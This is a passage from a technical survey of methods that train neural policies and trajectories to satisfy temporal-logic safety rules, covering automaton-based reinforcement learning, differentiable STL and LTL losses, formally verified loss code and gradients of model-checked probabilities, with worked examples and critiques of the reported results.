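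Zhang and colleagues report consistent reductions in violations, but the results from one of their two environments give little support for this. In ZonesEnv, a simulated robot moves between coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". The robot hit a wall in 3.7% of cases with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and in 4.3% and 4.7% with two versions of their method. The multipliers that weight the penalty ended at .0048 and .0018, so the penalty had almost no effect. Wall collisions are also separate from the zone rules, and the results table for this environment doesn't show how often the robot broke those rules.

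Even a multiplier that works perfectly limits only the cumulative cost. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a limit doesn't guarantee safety at every state. An agent could meet a 1% violation limit while always breaking the rule in one uncommon situation.

### Constraining the worst moment

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) replaces the limit on total cost with a condition on the worst moment of a run. For each automaton state, the program first reads what the agent must avoid from the transitions into failing states, and what it should achieve next from the remaining outgoing transitions. In the untested state, the release agent must avoid d and x, and its subgoal is t. In the tested state, it must avoid x, and its subgoal is d.

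The program then trains two networks. One estimates future reward, as in ordinary Q-learning. The other estimates the lowest safety margin from now on, where a margin is positive if the agent is safe and negative if it is not. The safety network trains towards

γ_c × min(margin now, estimate for the next step) + (1 − γ_c) × margin now

and γ_c rises towards 1 during training. For a run with margins .8, .3, −.2 and .9, the correct estimate at the start is −.2. The policy picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those with a positive safety estimate. No amount of task reward can buy a violation, provided the safety estimates are right. The safety network also has an easier job than one that predicts total cost, because only the sign of its answer matters.

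The method uses hindsight experience replay to deal with rare rewards. When the agent misses a subgoal, the method relabels the run as if the place the agent reached had been the subgoal, so the agent also learns from failed runs how to reach particular places.

Manganaris and colleagues tested five tasks on three simulated robots: a point moving on a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". Their first baseline, the Logical Options Framework, trains a separate policy for each subgoal and gives a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step. Their second uses reward machines with shaping and ends the episode at a failing state. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for the new method, the options framework and reward machines, in that order.

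| Task | Point | Quadcopter | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A, then B | 83.8 / 98.8 / 0 | 100 / 98.8 / 0 | 98.8 / 91.2 / 1.2 |
| Reach A and B in any order | 98.8 / 100 / 61.3 | 92.5 / 92.5 / 0 | 98.8 / 76.2 / 2.5 |
| Reach A, always avoid C | 100 / 0 / 3.8 | 95.0 / 15.0 / 2.5 | 85.0 / 8.8 / 3.8 |
| Avoid C until A, then reach B | 60.0 / 0 / 2.5 | 97.5 / 0 / 0 | 87.5 / 0 / 0 |
| Keep visiting A and B, always avoid C | 62.5 / 0 / 0 | 82.5 / 0 / 0 | 77.5 / 0 / 0 |

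The options framework matched the new method when there was nothing to avoid, but it almost always failed when there was, despite the penalty of 1,000. The new method wasn't fully reliable either. Its 60% success rate for the point robot has a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points over five training runs, as would happen if three runs always succeeded and two always failed.

Hindsight replay accounts for much of the new method's advantage over reward machines. Without it, average success on the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. Manganaris and colleagues also tried replacing the condition on the worst moment with a limit on total cost. Even with the best of the four limits they tried, success on the tasks with something to avoid fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

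They also trained a policy to move a robot arm between three points in a storage cabinet without touching the wall or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs. They then ran it on a real arm but give no success rate for those runs. They prove that the method converges to the best policy that obeys the rule, but only when there are finitely many states and actions, so the proof does not cover the robots in their experiments.

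### Learning the symbols from the rewards

All of this assumes that a program can label each step correctly. The policy-learning experiments in *DeepDFA* drop this assumption. The agent has the automaton for its task but doesn't know what the symbols look like. On a small grid inspired by the game *Minecraft*, it might have to visit a pickaxe and a gem before a door while avoiding lava, without knowing which cell holds which item.

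As in the image experiments, a labelling network learns the symbols through the soft automaton. The automaton predicts the reward at each step, and the network learns from the difference between predicted and actual rewards. The policy receives the observation and the probabilities of the automaton's states. The environment must still detect when the agent steps on lava, at least during training, so that it can send correct rewards.

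The experiments compared this agent with a recurrent network that had no automaton and with a reward machine that had perfect labels. All three used the same learning algorithm. Each setting had ten training runs and a maximum return of 100. The experiments used two reward schemes: a dense reward that depended on the automaton's distance from acceptance, and a sparse reward that was positive in accepting states, negative in failing states and zero elsewhere.

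With dense rewards, the reward machine always reached the maximum return, and DeepDFA came close, especially when the agent observed its coordinates instead of an image. The recurrent network's return was lower. With sparse rewards, the results depended on the kind of rule. On tasks with only places to visit, the reward machine's return reached about 70–80 and then fell, while the other two stayed lower. On tasks that also had places to avoid, DeepDFA and the reward machine both converged to a return of 0. The penalty was enough for the agents to learn the safety rule (avoid the forbidden cells), but they needed reward shaping to learn the eventuality rule (reach the goal). Perfect labels didn't help the reward machine here, because an untrained agent rarely completes such a task by chance.

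### Runs that never end

A DFA accepts or rejects a trace when the trace ends, so it can't check a rule such as "keep answering requests forever". A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. Some rules, such as "from some point on, the alarm stays off", also require a guess about when that point has come. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton allows such guesses only in its initial part and is deterministic afterwards. The policy makes the guess by taking an extra action. Safety rules are handled almost the same way as with a DFA, since a violation still happens at a definite step.

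The reward can no longer come at the end, so one scheme, which *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* adopts from earlier work, gives a reward of 1 − β at each visit to an accepting state. It discounts later rewards by β after such a visit and by γ after any other step. The expected return approaches the probability of satisfying the rule as β and γ approach 1, provided γ does so much faster.

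When β and γ are further from 1, the returns can rank policies incorrectly. For example, with β = .99 and γ = .9999, a policy that visits an accepting state at each of the first 1,000 steps and never again gets a return of almost 1, even though it breaks the rule. A policy that visits one every 1,000 steps forever obeys the rule but gets about .10. With β = .99999 and γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the first policy gets about .01 and the second about .99, so the ranking is correct, but values this close to 1 make learning slower and less stable.

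*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) uses such automata to train policies without a model of the environment. It proves that its reward leads to the highest possible probability of satisfying the rule when the state space is finite, but offers only experiments for continuous state spaces.

### Gradients through a simulator

Some environments supply derivatives. A differentiable physics simulator, for example, computes how a robot's next position and velocity respond to a small change in the force on each joint. But the labelling is still a problem, because a symbol such as "torso above the critical height" switches abruptly from false to true and its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

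*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, closes this gap with soft labels. Each basic statement has the form g(s) > 0, and the method gives it the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g(s))). A torso 2 cm above the threshold counts as "above" with probability .88, and one 2 cm below it with probability .12. The automaton then moves between its states with these probabilities, by the same matrix update as a soft automaton, and the reward is proportional to the probability of being in an accepting state. The chain rule connects the reward to the forces:

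∂G/∂a_t = ∂G/∂s_(t+1) × ∂s_(t+1)/∂a_t

The gradient is still tiny far from a threshold; at 10 cm, the derivative of the soft label is only about .00005. But it is much less noisy than an estimate from sampled returns, so even a small gradient can indicate the right direction. A gentler curve would spread the gradient further, but the labels would match the rule less well.

The paper also gives an upper bound on how far soft labels can shift the return, but the bound looks too low. Its proof uses the probability that every statement is labeled wrong at once, whereas one wrong label is often enough to cause an error. For example, if each soft label has a 1% chance of being wrong and the rule needs "a or b" when both are false, the chance of a false "yes" is about 2%, not the 0.01% that the proof would use.

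The experiments used a pole on a cart and three simulated robots called Hopper, Cheetah and Ant. Each robot had to keep its torso above a critical height at all times, return to a safer height repeatedly, and at some point speed up and then stop. The experiments compared two algorithms that use simulator gradients, SHAC and AHAC, with two that don't, PPO and SAC. The return, between 0 and 1, is a proxy for the probability of satisfying the rule.

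| Task | SHAC and AHAC | PPO and SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | above .8 within 20 million steps | all five SAC runs and one PPO run learned nothing useful in 100 million |
| Hopper | above .8 within 20 million steps | PPO needed 100 million; one SAC run got stuck |
| Cheetah | above .9 | PPO settled below the best policy; SAC failed |
| Ant | near the best policy quickly | both settled below it |

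These figures count simulator steps, not computing time, and a step takes longer when the simulator also computes derivatives. All four algorithms received the soft rewards, which made no difference to PPO and SAC, but SHAC and AHAC depended on them. With ordinary rewards, SHAC and AHAC mostly did worse than PPO and SAC and learned no reasonable policy for Cheetah or Ant. All four algorithms eventually succeeded on much simpler rules, such as "reach a certain speed", so the difficulty came from the temporal rule and not from controlling the robots.

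The method needs a differentiable simulator and symbols that depend on continuous quantities, such as height or speed. The release agent's symbols do not qualify because they represent events such as a deployment, which either happens or does not.

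## Losses computed from the formula without an automaton

The trace of a robot's run can hold positions and speeds instead of symbols. To run an automaton on it, a program must first convert these numbers into yes-or-no values, such as whether the robot is inside a forbidden zone. This conversion discards how far inside the robot is.

Computing the loss directly from the formula and a run's numerical values preserves how far the run is from obeying the rule. *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020) did this for robots that learn by imitating a person, so that the person could add rules such as "don't tip the cup until you are close to the container". This is differentiable trace checking, so a perfect score shows only that one run obeyed the rule.

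### From comparisons to violations

The method gives every part of the formula a violation score, which is 0 if the trace satisfies that part and grows the further the trace is from satisfying it.

| Formula | Violation at the current step |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| p and q | the larger of the two violations |
| p or q | the smaller of the two violations |
| always p | the largest violation of p from this step to the end |
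| eventually p | the smallest violation of p from this step to the end |
| p until q | the smaller of two numbers: the violation of q now, and the larger of p's violation now and the violation of "p until q" at the next step |

Suppose a robot must eventually come within 1 metre of a goal, and its distances at three steps are 4, 2.5 and 1.8 metres. The violations of "within 1 metre" are 3, 1.5 and 0.8, and the violation of the whole rule is the smallest of these, 0.8. Moving the last position 0.1 metres closer lowers the loss by 0.1, but small changes to the other two positions don't affect the loss, so they get no gradient.

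To spread the gradient, Innes and Ramamoorthy replace the minimum with a smooth version:

smooth minimum = −γ ln Σ e^(−v/γ)

Here each v is the violation at one step, and γ sets the amount of smoothing. With γ = 1, the loss is −ln(e^−3 + e^−1.5 + e^−.8), or about .33. The gradient with respect to each step's violation is that step's exponential term divided by the sum.

| γ | Loss | Gradient at steps 1, 2 and 3 |
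|---|---|---|
| 1 | .33 | .07, .31, .62 |
| .5 | .68 | .01, .20, .79 |
| .1 | .80 | .00, .00, 1.00 |
| hard minimum | .80 | 0, 0, 1 |

The smooth minimum understates the violation by up to γ ln n for n steps. If the robot spends all three steps half a metre outside the goal region, the loss at γ = 1 is .5 − ln 3, or about −.60, which is lower than the score for reaching the goal exactly. The smooth maximum, γ ln Σ e^(v/γ), overstates the violation.

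A loss is sound if a good score guarantees that the trace obeys the rule. The example shows that this loss is not sound at γ = 1. Innes and Ramamoorthy claim soundness only in the limit as γ approaches 0, where a loss of zero means that the rule holds.

### Adding rules to a demonstration

In the experiments, a network receives the start, the goal and the positions of nearby objects. It outputs the parameters of a dynamic movement primitive, a set of differential equations that generates a smooth path to the goal. Because the path is differentiable with respect to these parameters, the gradient of the logic loss can be backpropagated to the network's weights. Training gives equal weight (w = .5) to the logic loss and the imitation loss, which measures distance from the demonstrated path.

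| Rule | Logic loss after imitation alone | Logic loss after training with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object | .0695 | .0003 |
| Visit two points | .1257 | .0228 |
| Stay within a band | .0272 | .0002 |
| Stay below a speed limit | .0098 | .0090 |

Innes and Ramamoorthy write that training almost completely minimised the logic loss in all four cases. This is true of the first and third cases, but the speed rule hardly improved.

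The training also aims to make the rules hold for inputs outside the training data. Before each update, the program shifts a training input slightly in the direction that increases the violation, then trains the network on the shifted input. On 20 unseen inputs, this lowered the loss for "stay within a band" from .0022 to .0002. The gains for the other rules were smaller, and the loss for the speed rule fell only from .0070 to .0069. The search follows a gradient from one starting point, so it can miss violations that a model checker would find.

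A real PR-2 robot had to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The demonstrator had often tipped the cup too early. Adding the rule lowered the logic loss from .0833 to .0038, while the imitation loss rose from .0033 to .0293. The robot complied mostly by moving the cup sooner to the container, where the rule permits tipping, instead of holding it level for longer. Innes and Ramamoorthy report these losses but no count of spilled ducks.

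### Generating the loss from a proof

Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, compared that paper with its code and found that they disagreed. The code defined "not equal" differently and left out "until" altogether. To prevent such mismatches, they defined the formulas, their truth values, the loss and its derivative in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. They then proved two main theorems:

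- As γ approaches 0, the loss approaches 0 if and only if the trace satisfies the formula.
- For any positive γ, the derivative function gives the correct derivative of the loss with respect to every number in the trace.

Isabelle automatically translates the definitions into the programming language OCaml, and the machine-learning library PyTorch calls the resulting code to compute both the loss and its gradient.

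The theorems are about exact real numbers, but computers round. The exponentials in the smooth maximum can also exceed the largest number a computer can store. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, the 2025 successor, therefore proves that a rearranged formula is equivalent and generates code from it. As printed, the rearranged formula factors out the smaller of the two inputs, so at γ = .005 it would still overflow in standard double precision when the inputs differ by more than about 3.5. Factoring out the larger input would avoid this.

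The theorems also don't guarantee a useful gradient. Both verified versions give an empty trace a violation of 1, and "eventually" includes this value in its minimum. If a robot is 30 centimetres from a target and the program measures in centimetres, the distance is greater than 1, so the hard minimum is 1 at every step and the gradient is zero. If the program measures in metres, the violation is 0.3 and the gradient is nonzero. Innes and Ramamoorthy's formula doesn't include the extra 1.

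### What the trajectories did

Chevallier and Whyte trained the same kind of network on paths of 100 points, with γ = .005. Their "until" is the weak until. The table gives averages over five runs, and its last column shows how they interpreted the plotted paths.

| Rule | Imitation loss, without and with the rule | Logic loss, without and with the rule | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a disk | .0047 / .0146 | .0789 / .0239 | yes |
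| Visit two points | .0052 / .0312 | .1238 / .0049 | yes |
| Stay low until far enough right | .0036 / .0158 | .0970 / .0207 | not quite |
| Avoid a disk, visit a point, stay below a line (w = .5) | .0044 / .0318 | .1612 / .0291 | not quite |
| The same, with w = .8 | .0055 / .0358 | .1611 / .0269 | yes |

The path that broke the "until" rule has a lower logic loss than the one that avoided the disk. Smoothing explains much of this. A path that stays well clear of the disk at all 100 steps still scores γ ln 101, about .023, and cutting .02 into the disk at a single step would raise the score only to about .025. The training loss is therefore a poor test of compliance. Scoring finished paths with γ = 0, which the verified code allows, is a better one.

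Innes and Ramamoorthy report scores of .0003 and .0002, but with their printed formula and the same γ, no "always" rule over 100 steps can score below .023. They may have used the hard maximum for evaluation, or their code may have differed from the paper here too.

The 2025 version processes whole batches of traces as tensors, the arrays that deep-learning software uses. It runs the same experiments at least ten times faster than the 2022 code, which took a few minutes to a few hours per test. Its logic losses were between .019 and .049, and the paper describes most of the rules as visibly satisfied. But the loss for the rule about visiting two points was .0448. Smoothing can account for only about .0035 of that, so the paths missed at least one point by roughly .04 on average, on a plane where the forbidden disk has a radius of .1.

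Another experiment optimised the 50 points of a path directly, without a network. With only the rule "always stay outside the disk", the path sped up and jumped across the disk between two consecutive points, so no point lay inside and the loss was zero. Adding limits on speed and acceleration produced a wide arc around the disk instead. The speed limit of .15 per step would still, by itself, let a path cut about .03 into the disk between points without increasing the loss.

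The choice of path representation also mattered. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* tried to make a path loop twice by visiting four points in order. A weaker rule required only that the second point follow the first and the fourth follow the third, so it allowed other orders. A path made of freely movable points could satisfy this rule without forming the loops, because the loss for an "eventually" rule mostly moves one point at a time. Paths built from movement primitives formed both loops consistently, because changing the primitives' parameters bends the whole path. The smoothness of these paths produced the correct order, which the rule did not guarantee.

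### Rules with deadlines

Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches time windows to temporal operators. For example, F[5,10] (v > 20) means that v exceeds 20 at some moment between 5 and 10 seconds from now. An STL score, called *robustness*, is positive when the rule holds and negative when it is broken, so "and" takes the minimum of its parts' scores and "or" takes the maximum. Training maximises robustness or uses its negative as a loss.

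*GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) extended the Isabelle approach to STL, including unevenly sampled signals. At each new sample, the program subtracts the time since the previous sample from both ends of the formula's time window. With samples at 0, 0.4, 2.8, 5, 8 and 9.4 seconds, the window [5, 10] becomes [4.6, 9.6], then [2.2, 7.2], [0, 5], [−3, 2] and [−4.4, 0.6]. A sample counts if its window contains 0, so the last three count.

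They prove that the rule holds if robustness approaches a positive number as γ approaches 0, and is broken if robustness approaches a negative number. The theorem doesn't cover a limit of zero, which their formula for "always" can produce even for a clear violation. For every sample but the last, the formula takes the larger of x and the robustness at that sample, where x is the time until the window opens (negative after it opens). If a robot exceeds its speed limit by 5 just as the window opens, the sample scores max(0, −5) = 0. If it does so 0.4 seconds later, the sample scores max(−0.4, −5) = −0.4. Both scores equal x, so without smoothing they have no gradient towards a lower speed.

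In a case study by Chevallier and colleagues, a medical robot has 50 seconds to collect medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient and return to its dock. It must stay five seconds at both the cabinet and the patient, avoid the furniture and keep below a speed limit. They started with a path made of straight lines, and after 500 rounds of optimisation the path followed the rule. They adjusted the path itself and trained no network, so the result shows that the gradient can repair one path but not that a policy would learn the rule.

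### Soundness at the smoothing actually used

Some neural planners train on smoothed robustness. *Bridging Perception and Planning* (2025) uses the equivalent of γ = 1/300 and doesn't allow one temporal operator inside another. *LogiC-Diff* (2026) uses smoothed robustness in its training losses for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. A guarantee about γ approaching 0 is weaker than it sounds for these uses, because γ stays positive during training.

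Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, require soundness at a fixed γ. Subtracting the largest possible error from the smooth maximum achieves this, but the gradient is still spread over every step, so the steps that break the rule get a smaller share as the run gets longer. In their simulation, a robot arm must stay out of the area where a person reaches until it has picked up a part. When the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the violating steps' share of the gradient fell from 0.22 to 0.04.

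Damera and colleagues base their own method on a function called sparsemax, which gives zero weight to steps whose scores are far from the extreme. In the example with distances of 4, 2.5 and 1.8, at γ = 1, the weights become 0, .15 and .85, and the violation becomes 1.11. This errs on the safe side by overstating the true value of .8. In the robot-arm task, the violating steps kept all the gradient at every length. In a test with a simulated vehicle, an optimiser using the ordinary smooth score returned a path that broke the rule, while the path from the sparsemax version obeyed it with the required margin. These tests involved optimising trajectories, not training policies.

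### Scoring probabilities

Direct scoring also works when each step holds the probabilities of symbols. Andreoni and colleagues use fuzzy logic for this. Product logic has the same "and" and "or" as the fuzzy automaton, while Gödel logic uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The earlier two-step example of the release agent had an exact acceptance probability of .42. Fuzzy logic gives different answers:

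| Rule | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete the backup | .81 | .90 |
| No deployment before the tests pass | .63 | .60 |
| Eventually deploy | .76 | .70 |
| All three | .39 | .60 |

Product logic doesn't give the exact value because it treats the three requirements as independent, although they concern the same two symbols. The Gödel score is the probability that the tests pass at step 1. Raising the probability of deployment at step 2 doesn't change this score, so the deployment symbol gets no gradient.

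This restriction hurt learning when Andreoni and colleagues trained networks to recognise images from labels for whole sequences. With two classes of image, networks trained with either logic recognised 99.9% of images. With eight classes, they recognised 89.2% with product logic and 19.9% with Gödel logic.

Gödel logic isn't always the worse choice, though. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models* (2024), Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained a traffic-sign classifier with a rule that had no temporal operators. Of the five logics they tried, Gödel produced the highest compliance, 99.4%, compared with 22.2% without a logic loss. Classification accuracy fell from 56.7% to 34.8%. Gödel logic's min and max pass the gradient to only one term at a time, which may have done less harm here because the rule didn't cover a long sequence of steps.

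### Compared with running an automaton

Direct scoring avoids compiling the formula into a DFA, whose size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. But a simple recursive program that computes the score can still be slow. For the rule about visiting four points in order, it may evaluate up to t⁴ combinations of steps on a path of t points, or 100 million when t is 100, while a DFA for the same order needs only five states. Training with this rule took over 70 times as long per iteration as training with the weaker one.

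Andreoni and colleagues avoid the repeated work by calculating each part of the formula once per step, starting with the innermost part. For the four-point rule, that means about 100 values per operator. Their method also scaled much better than NeSyA to long sequences and complex formulas.

A DFA has an advantage over a formula loss when a policy chooses its actions one at a time, because the DFA's state can serve as the policy's memory. A formula loss scores a finished trace and gives the policy nothing to observe while it acts. The movement networks above didn't need this memory because they set the parameters of the whole path at the start.

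A violation is also harder to interpret than a probability. An acceptance probability of .99 means that one run in a hundred breaks the rule, whereas a violation of .01 could mean a centimetre too close or a hundredth of a metre per second too fast. If a formula limits both distance and speed, its violation is the larger of the two numbers, regardless of their units. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the distance violation by 100, which can make the gradient reduce that violation instead of the speed violation.

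## Differentiating the probability a model checker computes

A formula loss scores one finished run. In a random environment, the same policy can obey a rule in one run and break it in the next, so an engineer usually wants to know how likely it is to comply. A probabilistic model checker can calculate this probability from a model of the environment. The probability changes smoothly with the policy's action probabilities as long as none of them reaches zero, so training can follow its gradient.

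### From a policy to a set of equations

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a model checker such as Storm or PRISM into building the full list of states and transitions, solving equations and, optionally, producing diagnostic information.

With a fixed policy, the building stage produces the induced Markov chain. Gross and Spieker begin at the initial state and keep adding every state that can follow an action with nonzero probability. They then average over the actions:

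P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

In their example, the action "up" leads from cell A to cell B with probability .2, and the policy chooses "up" in cell A with probability .3. The action therefore contributes .2 × .3 = .06 to the probability of moving from A to B.

The chain doesn't yet contain the rule. To add it, the program pairs each environment state with a state of the rule's DFA, as in the product from reinforcement learning. A run obeys the rule if it reaches a pair whose DFA state is success. The probability of doing so is 1 from a success pair and 0 from any pair that can't reach one. For every other pair, it is the average of the probabilities at the possible next pairs. In matrix form, this is

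x = Ax + b

Here x is a list of probabilities, one for each undecided pair, and no longer the symbol for deleting the backup. A holds the probabilities of moving between undecided pairs, and b holds the probability of moving from each pair directly to success. The equations have exactly one solution, x = (I − A)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix. Its entry for the starting pair is the acceptance probability.

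### A release agent with unreliable tests

Suppose an agent has a release that hasn't passed its tests. It runs the tests with probability p and otherwise deploys, which breaks the rule. The tests pass with probability .9. If they fail, the agent chooses again with the same probabilities. Once they pass, it deploys and the run ends.

There are two undecided states, untested and tested:

```
                untested   tested
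A  =  untested    .1p       .9p         b  =   0
      tested       0         0                 1
```

From tested, the agent always succeeds. From untested, the equation is x = .1p·x + .9p, so

x = .9p / (1 − .1p)

At p = .5, the acceptance probability is .474. The agent might fail the tests any number of times, but the solution covers all of these runs because each failure leads back to the same state. This would not work if the model also counted the failed attempts, because it would then have infinitely many states. Volk and colleagues leave it to the user to avoid such unbounded counters.

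A program can also add up the probabilities of successful runs in order of length. Runs with at most one attempt give .45, and runs with at most two give .4725, which is close to the exact answer. Convergence can be much slower. If the tests passed only 1% of the time and the agent chose to test with probability .99, about 50% of runs would eventually succeed, but only 9% would succeed within the first ten attempts. The 9% figure is correct if real runs stop after ten attempts, but a large underestimate if they can continue.

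### The same number that sampling estimates

Each run scores 1 if the DFA accepts its trace and 0 if it doesn't. The acceptance probability is the average score over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. The equations give this average exactly. For the release agent, 1,000 sampled runs would typically give an estimate within about .016 of .474.

Sampling therefore estimates the same probability that model checking computes, if both use the same policy, environment model, rule and maximum run length. The global loss for sequence models estimates this probability from generated traces, with the network serving as both policy and environment. Its soft samples add some bias, and so does its logarithm, because the average of −log over noisy estimates is higher than −log of the true probability.

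For runs of limited length, a program can calculate the exact probability of reaching the goal in two ways. It can work backwards from the goal, calculating the chance of success from each state with one step left, then two, and so on. Or it can start at the initial state and push probability forward, adding up the probability that reaches the goal. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* that the two methods agree.

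The forward calculation is the soft automaton's update with the environment state included. Including it removes the error that comes from assuming the steps are independent, as long as the state records everything the policy's next choice depends on.

### The gradient

Let d stand for the derivative with respect to one parameter. Applying the product rule to x = Ax + b gives

dx = (dA)x + A dx + db

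and collecting the dx terms gives

(I − A) dx = (dA)x + db

The program solves for x first, so the right-hand side contains only known numbers. It then finds dx by solving another linear system with the same matrix, I − A.

For the release agent, the entries .1p and .9p have derivatives .1 and .9 with respect to p. At p = .5, the right-hand side for the untested state is .1 × .474 + .9 × 1 = .947. The left-hand side is .95 times the derivative, so the derivative is .947 / .95 = .997. Counting only one attempt would give .9, and counting two would give .99.

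Both numbers in this fraction have a meaning. The agent succeeds with probability .947 if it chooses to test now, and with probability 0 if it deploys. It visits the untested state 1 / .95 = 1.05 times per run on average, because it sometimes fails the tests and has to choose again. The same pattern holds for any policy with weights θ:

∂x₀/∂θ = Σ_s n_s Σ_a Q(s, a) ∂π(a | s)/∂θ

Here x₀ is the acceptance probability, s ranges over the undecided pairs, n_s is the expected number of visits to s, and Q(s, a) is the probability of success after taking action a there. The solution x gives every Q, and backpropagation through the network gives the last factor.

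Suppose a network outputs a score z and the agent tests with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). At z = 0, p is .5 and its derivative with respect to z is .25, so the derivative of the acceptance probability with respect to z is .997 × .25 = .249. With a logic loss of −ln x₀, the gradient is −.249 / .474 = −.526. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 raises z to .526 and p to .63, which raises the acceptance probability from .47 to .60.

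### Gradient descent on parametric Markov chains

A parametric Markov chain has transition probabilities that are formulas, such as .1p and .9p, instead of fixed numbers. *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability*, by Heck, Spel and colleagues, studies how to choose the parameters so that the chain meets a requirement, such as reaching a target with probability at least .9. Most of the chains model agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. If two states look the same to the agent, it has to use the same action probabilities in both, so the two states share parameters.

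A formula for the answer, like the one differentiated in the release example, can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Heck and colleagues avoid deriving one by inserting the current parameter values before solving, so the program only handles ordinary numbers. They solve one system of equations for x and another for each parameter.

They also keep every possible transition at a nonzero probability, because the computed probability can jump when a transition disappears. If an agent waits with probability p at each step and otherwise finishes, its probability of eventually finishing is 1 for any p below 1 but 0 at p = 1. The derivative is zero for every p below 1, so it can't be used to predict the jump. In theory, a softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly 1, but a computer may round the value to 1.

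Heck and colleagues implemented several versions of gradient descent in Storm and tested them on chains from robot navigation, networking and other problems. The most effective version combined momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, with updates based only on the sign of each derivative. It was always faster than particle swarm optimisation, which tries many parameter settings and moves them towards the best ones found. It was also faster than a method based on convex optimisation, often by a factor of at least ten, except on a problem about a rover sampling rocks.

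Gradient descent found a solution for a maze with 5,340 states and 2,624 parameters, but for one with 61,000 states and 29,749 parameters, every run reached the two-hour limit without finding one. If the program got stuck below the requirement, it restarted from a random point. It stopped as soon as it met the requirement, so these results don't show how quickly it would find the best policy.

Heck and colleagues suggest that ignoring the derivative's size worked well partly because many parameters had their best value at one end of their allowed range. A neural network's weights have no such range, so ignoring the size may not help when training one.

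The number of parameters matters more for a neural policy because it can assign different action probabilities to every state. With 40,960 states and three actions, there are 81,920 free probabilities, and a separate system for each would be impractical. A single additional system is enough, however:

(I − A)ᵀ n = e

The superscript T means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped, and e is 1 for the starting state and 0 elsewhere. The solution n gives the expected number of visits to each state. Together, n and x give the gradient for all the weights at once, so only two linear systems have to be solved, however large the network is.

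### Balancing the rule against the reward

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, combines this gradient with the gradient of the expected reward. In its example, a drone must carry hazardous material to a hospital in high winds, and each move goes in the chosen direction only 70% of the time. A rule requires the drone to avoid a playground with probability at least 0.75. The policy that earns the most reward, 142 on average, almost never avoids the playground.

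Following the average of the two gradients raised the probability of avoiding it to nearly 1, but the expected reward fell to just below 110. This policy was more cautious than the rule requires. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then used the rule's gradient only while the probability was below .75, and the reward's gradient the rest of the time. The probability settled into small swings around .75, and the reward rose to almost 120.

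Unlike a fixed logic weight, this method directly targets the required probability. The probability swings around the limit, so the last policy may fall slightly short. An engineer should keep the best policy that met the requirement. That policy is easy to identify because solving for x gives each policy's exact probability in the model.

They also trained agents with a shield, a program that blocks actions that would break the rule. In 24 random grid worlds, some agents followed only the reward gradient during this training. Their average probability of obeying the rule fell below .2 when the shield was removed, because the shield had blocked violations and the policy hadn't learned to avoid them.

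### Training against several models

An exact gradient for the wrong model can still produce an unsafe policy. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training on a set of models, one of which is presumably right. A verification program finds the model in which the current policy does worst. The method then takes ten gradient steps on that model and searches again.

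Their policies have a small, fixed memory, so each state of the induced Markov chain combines an environment state with a memory state. Training optimises expected reward instead of the probability of obeying a rule, but the equations have the same form. In a small grid with three possible obstacle positions, hitting the obstacle carries a penalty of 100. The trained policy's worst result corresponds to a collision probability of at most 2%.

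On a harder grid with about 12,000 possible layouts, the worst-case score was −206, compared with −230 for the best baseline. The largest set had more than 131,000 models of a device that manages its own power. There, choosing a model at random before each round of training, instead of searching for the worst case, gave much worse policies. The training does not protect against an environment outside the set. Galesloot and colleagues had to keep the controllers small because exact gradients for large ones took too much computation.

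### Estimating the gradient from runs

The exact method has to store the whole chain. Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, estimate the gradient from sampled runs instead. For each run, the program adds up the derivatives of the logarithms of the transition probabilities, then multiplies the sum by the run's final reward:

∂E[R] = E[R × Σ_t ∂ log P(s_t, s_(t+1))]

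For the release agent, let R be 1 if the run obeys the rule and 0 otherwise. Each decision to test contributes 1/p, which is 2 at p = .5.

| Attempts in a successful run | Probability | Sum of log-derivatives | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .45 | 2 | .900 |
| 2 | .0225 | 4 | .090 |
| 3 | .0011 | 6 | .007 |

The contributions add up to .997, the same gradient as before. A single run gives a poor estimate, but the average of 10,000 would typically be off by about .011. The estimate is correct on average if runs always end, their expected length is bounded, and some technical conditions hold. Cutting off long runs would bias the estimate.

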